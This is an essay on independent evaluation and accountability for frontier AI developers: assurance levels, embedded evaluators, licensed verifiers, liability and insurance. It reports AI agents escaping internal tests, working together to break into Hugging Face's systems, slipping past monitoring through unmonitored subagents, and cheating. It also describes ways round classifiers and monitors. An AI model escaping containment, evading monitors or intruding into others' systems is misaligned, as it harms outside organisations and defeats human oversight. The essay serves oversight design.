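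Some facts about AI tests are as easy to verify as a chlorine reading. An inspector could find out whether a developer ran a test it reported, which version of the model it used, whether the safeguards were on and whether the published score matches the records. Repeating a random selection of those checks could deter false statements, much as it did in Gujarat.

Assigning evaluators at random would be harder for frontier AI than it was in Gujarat, which had hundreds of plants and many auditors who could all take the same kind of measurement. Only a few organisations can test whether a frontier model could help someone make a biological weapon, so a developer assigned an evaluator at random might get one that cannot. Paying evaluators from a central pool would be easier but would solve only part of the problem, because evaluators would still need developers to give them access.

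The failure to revisit old approvals applies almost unchanged to AI. Ontario approved Well 5 in 1979 and never added the conditions it later imposed on new wells. Boeing extended MCAS after analysing an earlier version. AI developers change their models far more often than towns change their wells, and an evaluator may have to rely on the developer to say when the evaluator's tests need repeating, as METR did with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

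Ontario made one other change, and applying it to AI would not depend on measuring AI well. After the outbreak, the province required laboratories to send bad results directly to the ministry and the local medical officer, whatever their contract with the client said. An AI evaluator whose contract treats its findings as confidential is in much the same position as A&L was. For a water laboratory, any *E. coli* in a drinking water sample counts as a bad result, and a similar rule for AI would need its own definition.

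## Giving evaluators deeper access and stating how much they verified

Two proposals would keep the same parties but make it safer for them to rely on one another. One would grade audits by how much the auditor verified, so that readers could tell a checked fact from a company's assurance. The other would put evaluators inside the developer's offices, where they could check more of those assurances.

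### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which rank audits by how much confidence they provide. At the lower levels, the auditor depends heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one AI system. At the higher levels, the auditor assumes less and examines the whole company, including how it protects its secrets and how its managers make safety decisions.

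| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor can establish | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Much of what the company says | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Yes; it matches the best current practice |
| 2 | Less, because the auditor sees more non-public information | Risks across the company as well as in its systems | Proposed as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
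| 3 | Less again, though a serious deception might still succeed | More of the company's systems, processes and risks | No |
| 4 | Nothing that could hide a serious deception | That the company has not misled the auditor about anything important | No |

Deeper evaluations take more time. METR evaluated GPT-5 from outside OpenAI in three weeks. A METR employee who later worked with Anthropic's internal systems for three weeks could test only some of the company's monitoring and security.

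A result can also go out of date, even if its level is high. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their systems. They want each finding to list its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one stops being true. Under this rule, the evaluator's finding in the earlier hypothetical release would not have applied to the version with memory switched on.

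### One claim audited at two levels

Suppose a developer uses AI agents to write software in-house and claims that its monitor, a program that reads records of the agents' work, catches 80 percent of the harmful actions they attempt.

In a level 1 audit, the developer gives the auditor the monitor and 500 records in which the developer's staff have planted harmful actions. The monitor catches 400 of them. The auditor also reads a description of how the developer uses the monitor, and accepts it. A reader may infer that the monitor catches about 80 percent of harmful actions like these when it receives the records, but the auditor took it on trust that the monitor receives all of them.

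In a level 2 audit, the auditor repeats this test, then interviews staff and examines the live system. It traces a random sample of the agents' recent work and finds that 30 percent of the records did not reach the monitor. If harmful actions are equally common in monitored and unmonitored work, the company catches 80 percent of those in the 70 percent of work it monitors, or 56 percent of the total. It might catch almost none of the actions that matter most if an agent can choose to work where nothing is monitored.

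Both auditors could truthfully write that the monitor caught 80 percent of the planted actions, but only the second could tell a regulator how well the company was protected. Even the second auditor might have been deceived if the company had hidden a whole group of agents.

METR already gives readers some of this information without a formal scale. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the non-public evidence METR used, all of which came from Anthropic: five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR also tried to mark each place where this evidence affected its conclusions, so readers can see where the company's word mattered.

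### The first evaluator inside a developer

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. The first took place in March 2026, when David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its own AI agents (METR, 2026).

Rein's findings resemble those of the hypothetical level 2 audit. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recounts that Anthropic's monitoring missed the work of subagents, which are agents that another agent starts. Anthropic fixed that bug within 24 hours of METR finding it. Another flaw let agents' activity escape monitoring, and METR described it as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An evaluator testing the model from outside would have had little chance of finding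 this second flaw.

METR also concluded that none of the flaws severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. But one person did this work and examined only part of the company's defences. In its account, METR does not mention any test of whether Anthropic's staff reviewed the monitor's alerts in time to prevent harm.

### The Hugging Face incident

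In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally, and had meant to keep isolated, worked together to break into Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company had not intended to release, so outsiders who test finished models shortly before launch would never have received it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the incident. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was then preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but its argument holds for the prototype.

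About 5 percent of the agents, however, ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had tested before its public release in June and found unusually prone to cheating. METR's test was a useful warning about the model, but it could not show how well OpenAI would contain or watch it internally. OpenAI has reported that less than 0.1 percent of its internal agent traffic goes unmonitored, but the monitors that read a model's reasoning were not running on the tests that led to the break-in.

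*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also describes cases similar to OpenAI's, in which models from Anthropic and Meta got out of badly configured internal tests and into other organisations' systems. These risks came from combining a capable model with a company's own test set-up, but a pre-release test usually examines only the model.

### Six days at OpenAI

After the incident, OpenAI let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, investigate on site. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they could and could not do in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They planned to spend two days there, but OpenAI invited them back twice and they spent six.

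METR's investigators agreed with OpenAI to examine seven questions, mostly about what the agents had done and why. OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation and its planned repairs. A regulator who heard that METR had investigated the incident might assume that METR had checked the repairs too. OpenAI's technical report mentions the outside assessment, but the investigators did not see that report before publication, and confirming its claims was not part of their job.

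The investigators tested whether OpenAI had given them enough evidence. On their first two visits, they worked from about 285 records of agents' activity that OpenAI had selected. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196 records, including some they already had. They then took a random sample of 100 messages that agents had sent each other and checked whether they had the record of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their records had sent well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. This is a good example of justified reliance, because the investigators still needed OpenAI's data but found an independent way to check how much was missing.

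The records were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the break-in. Those agents made errors that the investigators sometimes did not notice for a while. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had lied to them, though they saw no specific case of it. They also could not question the prototype itself, which OpenAI had deactivated.

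### What companies promised and what they have done

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting an outside review team with ongoing access, including desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its own risk staff. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter signed by more than 100 people, sets out the terms that would make such arrangements credible. The signatories wanted evaluators to control what they publish and to have no other significant business with the developer. They also wanted each company to host several organisations and let them report where they disagreed with one another or with the company's staff.

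Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its results. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can still require some redactions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

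A week later METR published the results of another exercise, in which one of its employees and one from Redwood spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring. They found several new vulnerabilities, as the exercise at Anthropic had. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR will set its own priorities within the access OpenAI has agreed to give.

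Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes these agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI gives each organisation access to some of the resources its researchers use, depending on what OpenAI decides the assessment needs. Much of an evaluator's job is to find the unexpected, but evaluators on these terms may have to ask before looking into something unexpected that an employee could usually investigate freely.

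Apollo's agreement is the clearest example of how the new terms could reduce blind reliance. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and test four claims, including that models have not tried to subvert the company during internal use. Cotra had complained that companies rarely make claims an outsider could verify or refute, but these are specific enough for Apollo to refute if they are false.

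The agreement also covers what employees tell Apollo. Apollo may publish such information only if it can establish the facts independently or if OpenAI formally attests to them, in which case OpenAI can be held to the attestation. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

This rule could still keep important evidence from the public. Suppose an OpenAI employee told Apollo that the company had cancelled a test because Apollo was coming. If Apollo found no record of the decision, OpenAI could stop it from publishing the employee's account.

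### Whether embedded evaluators can stay independent

An evaluator who works alongside a developer's staff for months may come to like them, share their assumptions or hope to be hired. The developer also controls whether the evaluator comes back. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged this pressure at OpenAI. They knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and they wrote that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions.

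Other industries have rules for inspectors who work on site. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised, and nuclear inspectors rotate between plants. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests adapting both rules and having colleagues who are not embedded at the developer review the findings. But rotation loses the knowledge of a company's systems that is much of the reason for embedding evaluators.

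Who the evaluator works for also matters. Goodfire's findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may make OpenAI's models safer, but a regulator should count it as part of OpenAI's own safety effort, not as an outside check.

Embedding could create new forms of deference. If METR attacks a developer's monitoring every few months, the developer might spend less time attacking it itself. Evaluators who can read all of the developer's results might also investigate less carefully. They could reduce that risk by running their own tests before reading the developer's results. No published evidence yet shows either effect at an AI developer.

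A simpler danger is a shortage of evaluators. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* acknowledges that evaluation organisations may have to move staff away from pre-release tests. If a developer or regulator assumed that those tests were continuing as before, embedded assessments would have created a new gap while closing another. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, which should help, though new staff will need time to learn the work.

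### Whether a grade would invite too much trust

An audit's level describes how closely the auditor looked, not how safe the company is. A level 2 audit might find terrible security, while a careful company might have only a clean level 1 audit. If companies could advertise the level without the auditor's conclusions, customers might mistake a higher level for a better result. Stating only that an embedded assessment took place could mislead people in the same way.

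An audit report also has to state its scope beside the level. An auditor could verify a developer's defences against hackers thoroughly without looking at biological weapons. A government institute that saw only "level 2" might then move its biologists to another company's model. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to follow a standard structure that gives the scope, level, conclusions and reasoning.

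Some increase in trust would be desirable, because a regulator can reasonably spend its time on something else if an auditor has verified that a developer ran a test properly. But as in the laboratory experiments, an auditor's good record could lead others to check less. Fewer people would then be looking for the auditor's mistakes, so the grade would need to stay accurate.

Brundage and colleagues propose a body that would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. It would resemble the board that oversees accounting firms in the United States, and the government would have final approval of its standards. Such a body could repeat part of an audit, as the engineers in Gujarat repeated pollution readings. Others might rely on this body too, so it would need to publish which audits it had partly repeated and what it had found.

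Nobody has tested how people respond to these grades. Researchers could show officials the same findings with and without a grade, and ask which further checks they would order. If officials who saw a high grade skipped checks that the audit had not covered, the grade would be harmful.

### Who receives a finding and who must act on it

Better evidence does little good if nobody has to respond to it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. This is a realistic worry, because the Belfer researchers could not find an adequate public response to most serious findings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* sets out four options for where a finding could go.

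| Route | What the recipient can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No formal route; the evaluator tells the developer's staff | Fix the fault quickly | Senior managers may never hear about it |
| A named senior employee responsible for safety | Review the finding and oversee the response | May want to play it down, or lack the authority to make the company act |
| The board or another oversight body | Make managers act, if it has the power | Needs real independence and a clear rule on what reaches it |
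| A government body | Investigate or order repairs, where the law allows | Developers may stop volunteering for assessments |

METR's first exercise at Anthropic seems to have had no formal route for its findings. The informal approach worked for the subagent bug, which Anthropic had good reason to fix and could fix in a day. A finding that called for delaying a profitable model would be a much harder test.

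The paper recommends that every finding go to a named senior employee, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who would be formally accountable for overseeing the response. Serious or unresolved findings would also go to the board or a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The developer would have to publish which recommendations it was adopting and why it had rejected any others. Outsiders could then tell whether a problem had been fixed quietly or not fixed at all, which the Belfer researchers often could not do.

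Under this plan the named employee must organise a response, but the company may decide to do nothing if it explains why. The paper also doesn't specify which findings are serious enough for the board. A contract with an embedded evaluator could set a trigger for some faults, much as Ontario's rule did for bad water samples. For example, it could require that the board be told of any gap that lets agents avoid monitoring if the company has not closed it within seven days. A trigger for a general worry that a model is becoming deceptive would be much harder to write.

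Evaluators also have to find out whether the company acted on their findings. If they leave after three weeks, they may not learn until the next visit that a fix failed or was never made. This is one of the stronger arguments for continuous assessments, which the paper prefers to occasional ones.

The paper reserves reporting to a government for especially serious concerns that the company's own bodies have failed to address. It treats this as a next step and says it may be difficult to arrange while assessments are voluntary. In the meantime, it recommends that contracts protect individual evaluators who report serious dangers to the authorities. Such reports would be most useful to an authority with the power to act on them, such as the EU AI Office.

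## Assigning each party a distinct duty

A serious finding may have no effect because nobody has to act on it, even when evaluators work inside a developer's offices and state exactly what they verified. Several proposals try to prevent this by giving each party a job that it cannot leave to anyone else. Some divide the work within a company, and others among the company, a licensed verifier and the state. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, favours compulsory insurance, so that somebody with money at stake does the checking.

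### Three lines of defence inside a company

Many banks and other large companies divide risk management into three "lines of defence". *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) suggests how AI developers could do the same. The first line is the researchers and product managers who build the models and are responsible for the risks. The second line, such as a risk or compliance team, helps them and challenges their decisions. The third line, internal audit, examines the other two and reports to the board.

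The scheme gives each risk a named owner. In a research lab, the owner would be the project's lead researcher, and an executive such as the chief scientific officer would be ultimately responsible. Carlucci and colleagues found no such owner for four of the controls they mapped.

Some critics think the three lines produce something like mutual deference. Schuett quotes the objection that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Another objection is that the second line may not realise it sees only what the first line chooses to show it, which is also a problem for outside evaluators.

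There is little evidence on whether the three lines of defence reduce risk. Schuett found no high-quality study of the question, although 75 percent of internal auditors in a 2015 survey said their organisations used the model. In a survey of 37 audit chiefs at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. Risk may have fallen more in the audited units, or their managers may have felt safer because an auditor had visited.

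### Who should write the tests

Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, divide up a narrower job, which is writing the tests that evaluators later run. They compare four approaches:

- A government institute writes the test alone. It can use classified information and is independent of developers, but the work is expensive.
- The institute writes the test with hired experts. It gains their knowledge but has to spend time coordinating.
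- An institute or a company funds outsiders to write the test. Several groups can try different methods, but the funder has less control over quality.
- The developer writes the test. It has the expertise and can do the work cheaply, but it benefits from a test that its model will pass.

The paper uses nine criteria to choose who should write a test, in two steps. The first step is to identify which parties are capable of writing it, which depends on expertise, security clearance, money and access to the model. The second is to choose the most suitable of those parties. A fast writer is better when the danger is urgent, and an independent one when the harm would fall mostly on the public. If the writer's interests differ from the public's, it also matters whether a public body could recognize a bad test.

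The paper recommends different parties for two biological weapons tests. It assigns government institutes to test whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced weapon, because writing that test may require classified information and deep access to the model. Testing whether a model's unclassified help makes novices more capable requires neither. For that test, the paper recommends funding several outside groups, and perhaps also requiring developers to write tests that others can verify.

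Thurnherr and colleagues do not want one institute to write all the tests, because budget cuts could turn it into a "single point of failure". They also warn that people often need to know how a test was made to interpret its results. An evaluator who runs someone else's test without that knowledge is relying on the test's writer.

### Licensed verifiers

Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* goes further, proposing that developers buy oversight from private regulators, which the government would license and hold to account. American bills usually call these private bodies independent verification organisations, or IVOs. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the idea, describes a voluntary version in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. The government sets safety outcomes, licensed organisations compete to verify them, and companies opt in to earn public trust and legal clarity.

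The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides the duties in the most detail. The bill went to two House committees in July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its verification rules apply to developers that had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the previous three years.

| Party | Duty under the bill | When |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Publish and follow a safety framework | Continuously |
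| Compliance auditor | Check whether the developer followed its framework | Every year |
| IVO | Judge whether the framework, monitoring and safeguards are adequate | At least every six months |
| Developer | Tell the IVO what it will do about each recommended fix | Within 14 days of the IVO's report |
| IVO | Judge whether that response is adequate | Within another 7 days |
| IVO | Refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce | Within 72 hours |
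| Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | License IVOs, and order repeat checks of their findings or of the developer's fixes | At any time |
| Secretary of Commerce | Suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk | At any time |

An Illinois auditor will check a developer against the developer's own standard. An independent verification organization (IVO) would also judge the standard, by asking whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest IVOs could easily disagree about that, but at least the developer would not decide what counts as passing. The IVO would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not withhold a bad result.

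The bill makes it risky for an IVO to trust a developer too readily. An IVO loses its licence if the models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had found the problem and recommended a good enough fix that the developer failed to make. This rewards thoroughness, though it could encourage IVOs to recommend many fixes to protect themselves.

The duty to repair faults is less clear. The IVO gives its opinion on what the developer has done or intends to do, so it may approve a plan that the developer never carries out. The verification rules allow fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to report, but not for turning down a recommended fix. The Secretary can suspend a model only if the catastrophic risk is imminent. A serious weakness that posed no imminent catastrophic risk could therefore remain after everybody had met their deadlines, unless it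 also violated the developer's framework or the government's minimum rules for frameworks.

Someone also has to check the IVOs. Brundage and colleagues would give this job to the separate body they propose for auditing auditors, whereas the bill gives it to the Under Secretary. The bill also requires Congress's audit office to report every year on whether there are enough IVOs and whether they are independent of the industry. The report does not have to include how often the Under Secretary ordered a repeat check, so an Under Secretary who never ordered one might escape notice.

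Developers would hire their own IVOs. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* calls this the key design flaw of the IVO model, because an IVO that depends on developers for income has a reason to be lenient. The auditors in Gujarat had the same conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms that would stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor.

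### When a certificate limits liability

"Safe harbour" has two meanings in this debate. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop where speakers wanted one for evaluators, so that people who test models in good faith would not face legal trouble. Other proposals would protect a developer whose model has passed a verifier's checks. This second kind affects how closely a court examines the developer after someone has been hurt.

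The protection could take at least three forms. The strongest is a full shield from lawsuits for harm. According to AI Frontiers, California's SB 813, which failed in 2026, would have given this to developers who met the standards of an accredited private organisation. A weaker form is a rebuttable presumption, which Digital Watch's conference session summary, *Who Watches the Watchers*, attributes to Fathom. A court would presume that a certified company had taken great care, and the injured person would have to prove otherwise.

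Connecticut has enacted the weakest form (UConn, *2026 Legislative Session Summary*, 2026). According to an official analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), the state may approve up to five IVOs for a pilot scheme that runs from October 2027 to March 2031. A company sued for injury or property damage may present its certificate as evidence. It loses this right if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a fix the IVO required. It can never use the certificate against the state's attorney general or a state agency.

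Suppose a developer could spend $20 million on an extra safeguard that would lower the chance of a $5 billion accident by one percentage point. The safeguard would prevent $50 million of expected harm, so it is well worth having. But the developer compares the safeguard's cost with the damages it expects to avoid paying.

| Legal effect of the certificate | Chance that injured people win in court | Expected damages avoided | Is the safeguard worth $20 million to the developer? |
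|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | $40 million | Yes |
| Evidence the court can weigh | 60% | $30 million | Yes |
| Presumption of care | 30% | $15 million | No |
| Full shield | 0% | $0 | No |

Defenders of certification could reply that the first row is too optimistic, because injured people may find it hard to prove what went wrong inside a model. If they would win only 30 percent of the time even without a certificate, the developer would not buy the safeguard, but a good IVO might require it. On this view, the developer receives legal protection in exchange for meeting a higher standard than the courts would have enforced. A Fortune article (2026) supporting the FRONTIER Act adds that verification would build expertise outside the companies and allow insurers to enter the market.

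The value of this bargain depends on the verifier. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) prefers to keep liability because it grows automatically with the risk and leaves developers to find the cheapest way of reducing it. The institute would let developers and their customers divide liability by contract, but not limit the claims of outsiders, who never agreed to those contracts.

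A full shield would require courts by law to defer to the verifier, because they could not ask whether its check covered the matter and was done well. Under Connecticut's rule, by contrast, a certificate counts only for the harms that the state approved the IVO to verify, the injured person can argue that the IVO did a poor job, and state officials must still reach their own conclusions. The presumption falls between the two, and might be almost as strong as a shield if injured people could not get the developer's records.

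The verification section of the FRONTIER Act protects IVOs rather than developers. Nobody could sue an IVO over a catastrophe unless the IVO had caused death or serious injury through wilful misconduct. Without this protection, a single claim could bankrupt any IVO, and Thurnherr and colleagues note that uncertainty about liability can keep evaluators out of the field. But the protection also leaves a merely careless IVO with little to fear except losing its licence.

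### Insurance in place of a verifier

Compulsory insurance would give the job of assessing a developer to a company that loses money if its assessment is wrong, which is why the AI Frontiers essay prefers it to IVOs. The Institute for Law & AI adds an argument from fire insurance. A homeowner deciding whether to pay to make a house fire-resistant does not count the protection it gives the neighbours, but an insurer that covers the whole street does. Similarly, an insurer that covered several AI developers would benefit from research that made all their models safer.

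There are several ways to arrange this:

- Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory scheme run by a government agency. Developers would pay a fee for each training run above a certain size, based on the computing power used and the efficiency of the methods. A fee based only on these would charge a careful developer as much as a careless one.
- AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds. Investors put up money, receive regular payments from the developer, and can lose their money if a defined disaster happens. Regulators could require every developer to have a minimum amount of this cover.
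- Oxford Law Blogs (2025) discusses making developers partly liable for one another's disasters. Rivals would then have a reason to monitor each other, and might set up a shared insurance fund as many large American law firms have done.

An insurer still needs facts about the developer. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that insurers cannot see how their customers use AI or whether those customers have the controls they claim. It notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed good ways to verify such controls. Some insurers would rather stay out of AI. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites a report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI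 agents and chatbots.

Insurers also care only about losses up to the limit of the policy. If a policy pays out at most $10 billion, the insurer loses the same amount in a $20 billion disaster as in a $100 billion one, so it has no financial reason to demand a safeguard that would reduce the damage from $100 billion to $20 billion. Insurance is therefore a weaker remedy for the worst outcomes, which worry many AI researchers most.

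An insurer that lacked information would probably ask to see an IVO's certificate. If the IVO had relied on the developer's word, and a regulator was then reassured that an insurer had accepted the risk, insurance would have added another party to the chain without adding another check. The arrangement would work better if the insurer chose and paid the IVO, because the IVO's income would then depend on a party that wants to learn about problems before it issues a policy.

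### One claim and five duties

Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards stop a new model from giving serious help with biological weapons. It has trained the model to refuse such requests and added a classifier, a separate program that scans each conversation and blocks dangerous replies. None of these proposals covers every step of checking the claim, but the following allocation combines parts of several.

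| Duty | Who has it | What happens if they do nothing | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produce the evidence | The developer's safety team | There is no tested claim | The IVO, when it asks for the records |
| Attack the safeguards | An outside evaluator; a government institute if the attack needs classified knowledge | Weak safeguards look strong | Possibly nobody |
| Verify the process | An IVO | The results may describe a different version of the model | The licensing office, if it repeats some of the work |
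| Decide on release | A named executive at the developer | The launch waits, if it needs a signature | Everyone at the company |
| Confirm the fix | The evaluator who found the fault | The fault may still be there | The IVO, if it keeps a list of open faults |

**Evidence.** The safety team makes 2,000 requests for dangerous help, and the safeguards block 1,990 of them, or 99.5 percent. If every attempt has the same chance of success, somebody who could try 200 times would have about a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. The team therefore also has to show that the company would close the person's account long before the 200th attempt. If the team produced no evidence, the IVO would find out quickly because it would have nothing to verify.

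An evaluator's failure to attack the safeguards properly is much harder to spot. A report that nobody could get past them might mean that they are strong or that the evaluator hardly tried. To help tell which, the IVO could plant five weaknesses in the evaluator's copy of the model, using harmless stand-ins for the dangerous topics. A thorough evaluator with an 80 percent chance of finding each weakness would almost never miss all five, while a lazy one with a 10 percent chance would miss all five 59 percent of the time. The IVO should closely question any evaluator who found none.

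**Process.** The IVO confirms that the evaluator attacked the version the company plans to release, that the classifier was on, and that nobody has removed inconvenient results from the records. An IVO that signed the form without doing these checks could go undetected until the licensing office repeated one of them.

**Release.** If a launch needs an executive's signature, the model stays off the market until someone signs. Executives who want to launch will not forget to sign, so the greater danger is that they sign too easily. Requiring them to explain in writing why they are launching despite an unresolved fault would leave a record for the IVO and the regulator. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the model stays on sale if the Secretary of Commerce does nothing.

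**Fix.** When an evaluator finds wording that gets a dangerous answer past the classifier, the developer blocks it. The evaluator then has to try variations, because the developer may have blocked only the exact wording in the report. This duty is the easiest to neglect, since by then the evaluator may have moved on to another company's model and the developer has reason to consider the matter closed. It would help if the IVO kept the fault on its list until the evaluator who found it confirmed the repair.

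### What happens if duties never overlap

Under this allocation, most duties are assigned to only one party each, which makes each of those parties a single point of failure. If each of the five duties has a 95 percent chance of being done properly, and failures are independent, the chance that all five are done properly is only 77 percent. An evaluator with a blind spot would miss the same weakness in every model, and there would be no second evaluator to find it.

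Some tasks at the boundaries between duties may also be assigned to nobody. Suppose a cloud company sells the developer's model to its own customers. The developer thinks the cloud company is running the classifier, while the cloud company thinks the safeguards are built into the model. The evaluator attacked the developer's own website, as its contract required, and the IVO verified that attack. The cloud company's customers therefore have a model without a classifier, even though every party did its job.

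An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute similarly criticises AI risk management in general. When each organisation deals only with its own component, nobody coordinates the response to harms caused by interactions between components. The essay compares this to the response to Hurricane Katrina. The authorities built a $14.5 billion flood control system, although the broken levee was only one cause of the disaster, and weak public services and other crumbling infrastructure had made it worse.

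The Milstar satellite case is even stronger evidence for the objection, because its testers already had distinct duties and none of those duties covered the tape with the wrong number. At Walkerton, the health inspector was respecting the division of labour when he left it to the ministry to act on an unfavourable inspection report.

The objection shows that distinct duties are not enough, but they are still useful. Naming the party that must act removes the volunteer's dilemma, and that party cannot later excuse itself by saying it thought somebody else was doing the work.

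One way to handle the boundaries between duties is to make someone responsible for them. The Knight essay recommends that policymakers begin by mapping all the technical and organisational parts that contribute to a harm. Someone could then compare that map with the list of duties and assign any parts not covered. The FRONTIER Act would provide some of the information needed, since IVOs must report any important limits on what they could examine. But nobody can map a danger they have not thought of, so it also helps if several people are free to look outside their own areas.

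### Three ways to divide the work

There are at least three ways to combine distinct duties with overlap. To compare roughly how much work each requires, suppose that one full attack on the biological safeguards takes an evaluator 60 working days.

| Design | Cost of the attack | Fault it guards against best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive duties: one party does each job | 60 days | Confusion about whose job it is | One failure can go unnoticed, and boundaries may have no owner |
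| Deliberate overlap: two evaluators do the same job without seeing each other's results | 120 days, plus time to compare results | A mistake or lack of effort by one evaluator | Expensive, and nobody has to act on the results unless another rule says so |
| Exclusive decisions with overlapping inspection: one person answers for each decision, and several parties may inspect the work behind it | 60 days, plus perhaps 15 for a second party to repeat a sample | Unclear responsibility, and neglect that nobody would otherwise see | A sample can miss a rare fault, and inspectors may still rely on each other |

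Exclusive duties take the least work and are best suited to simple facts. For example, only one party needs to confirm which version of a model an evaluator tested, because the answer is easy to check again if anyone doubts it.

Deliberate overlap is worthwhile only if neither party can see the other's work, since people in the Berlin experiments searched less when they could see a partner's marks. If one party handled each of the five duties and had a 95 percent chance of doing it properly, the chance that all five were done properly would be about 77 percent. Assigning two independent parties to each duty, with the same 95 percent chance each, would raise the chance that at least one party did each duty properly to about 99 percent. Even if sharing made both parties less careful, it would still be an improvement unless each did the job properly less than about 78 percent of the time.

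Blinding also makes it possible to estimate how many faults remain, which can't be done if one evaluator has read the other's report. Suppose the first evaluator finds 12 ways past the safeguards, the second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second evaluator found half of the first one's faults, so it probably finds about half of all faults, which suggests a total of about 20. Together they found 16, leaving about 4. The true number could be higher if both evaluators tend to miss the same faults.

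Overlap has drawbacks besides expense. Blinded pairs in the image-search experiment also raised more false alarms, and somebody has to investigate each one. So few organisations can test biological safeguards that using two on one model may leave none for another.

Under **exclusive decisions with overlapping inspection**, one executive is responsible for the release and one evaluator for confirming each fix, but the IVO, the government institute and the regulator can all examine the same evidence. None of their inspections counts as permission, so the executive cannot defend a bad decision by saying that the institute had seen the model.

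The FRONTIER Act resembles this design in several ways. An IVO may hire specialists for part of an assessment but remains responsible for all of it. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary before suspending a model but does not need the Under Secretary's agreement. The compliance auditor and the IVO both report on whether the developer followed its framework. An IVO that copied the auditor's conclusion would add nothing, but the bill does not require the two to work separately.

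For most safety claims, the third design seems to offer the most for the effort, because it makes someone accountable for each decision while letting others inspect. Inspectors may still relax when they know someone else is responsible, so their work needs occasional testing with planted faults. A regulator could reserve blinded double attacks for the few claims where a single missed fault might cause irreversible harm. The biological safeguards in the example are an obvious candidate, though the shortage of qualified evaluators would limit how often the regulator could require these attacks.
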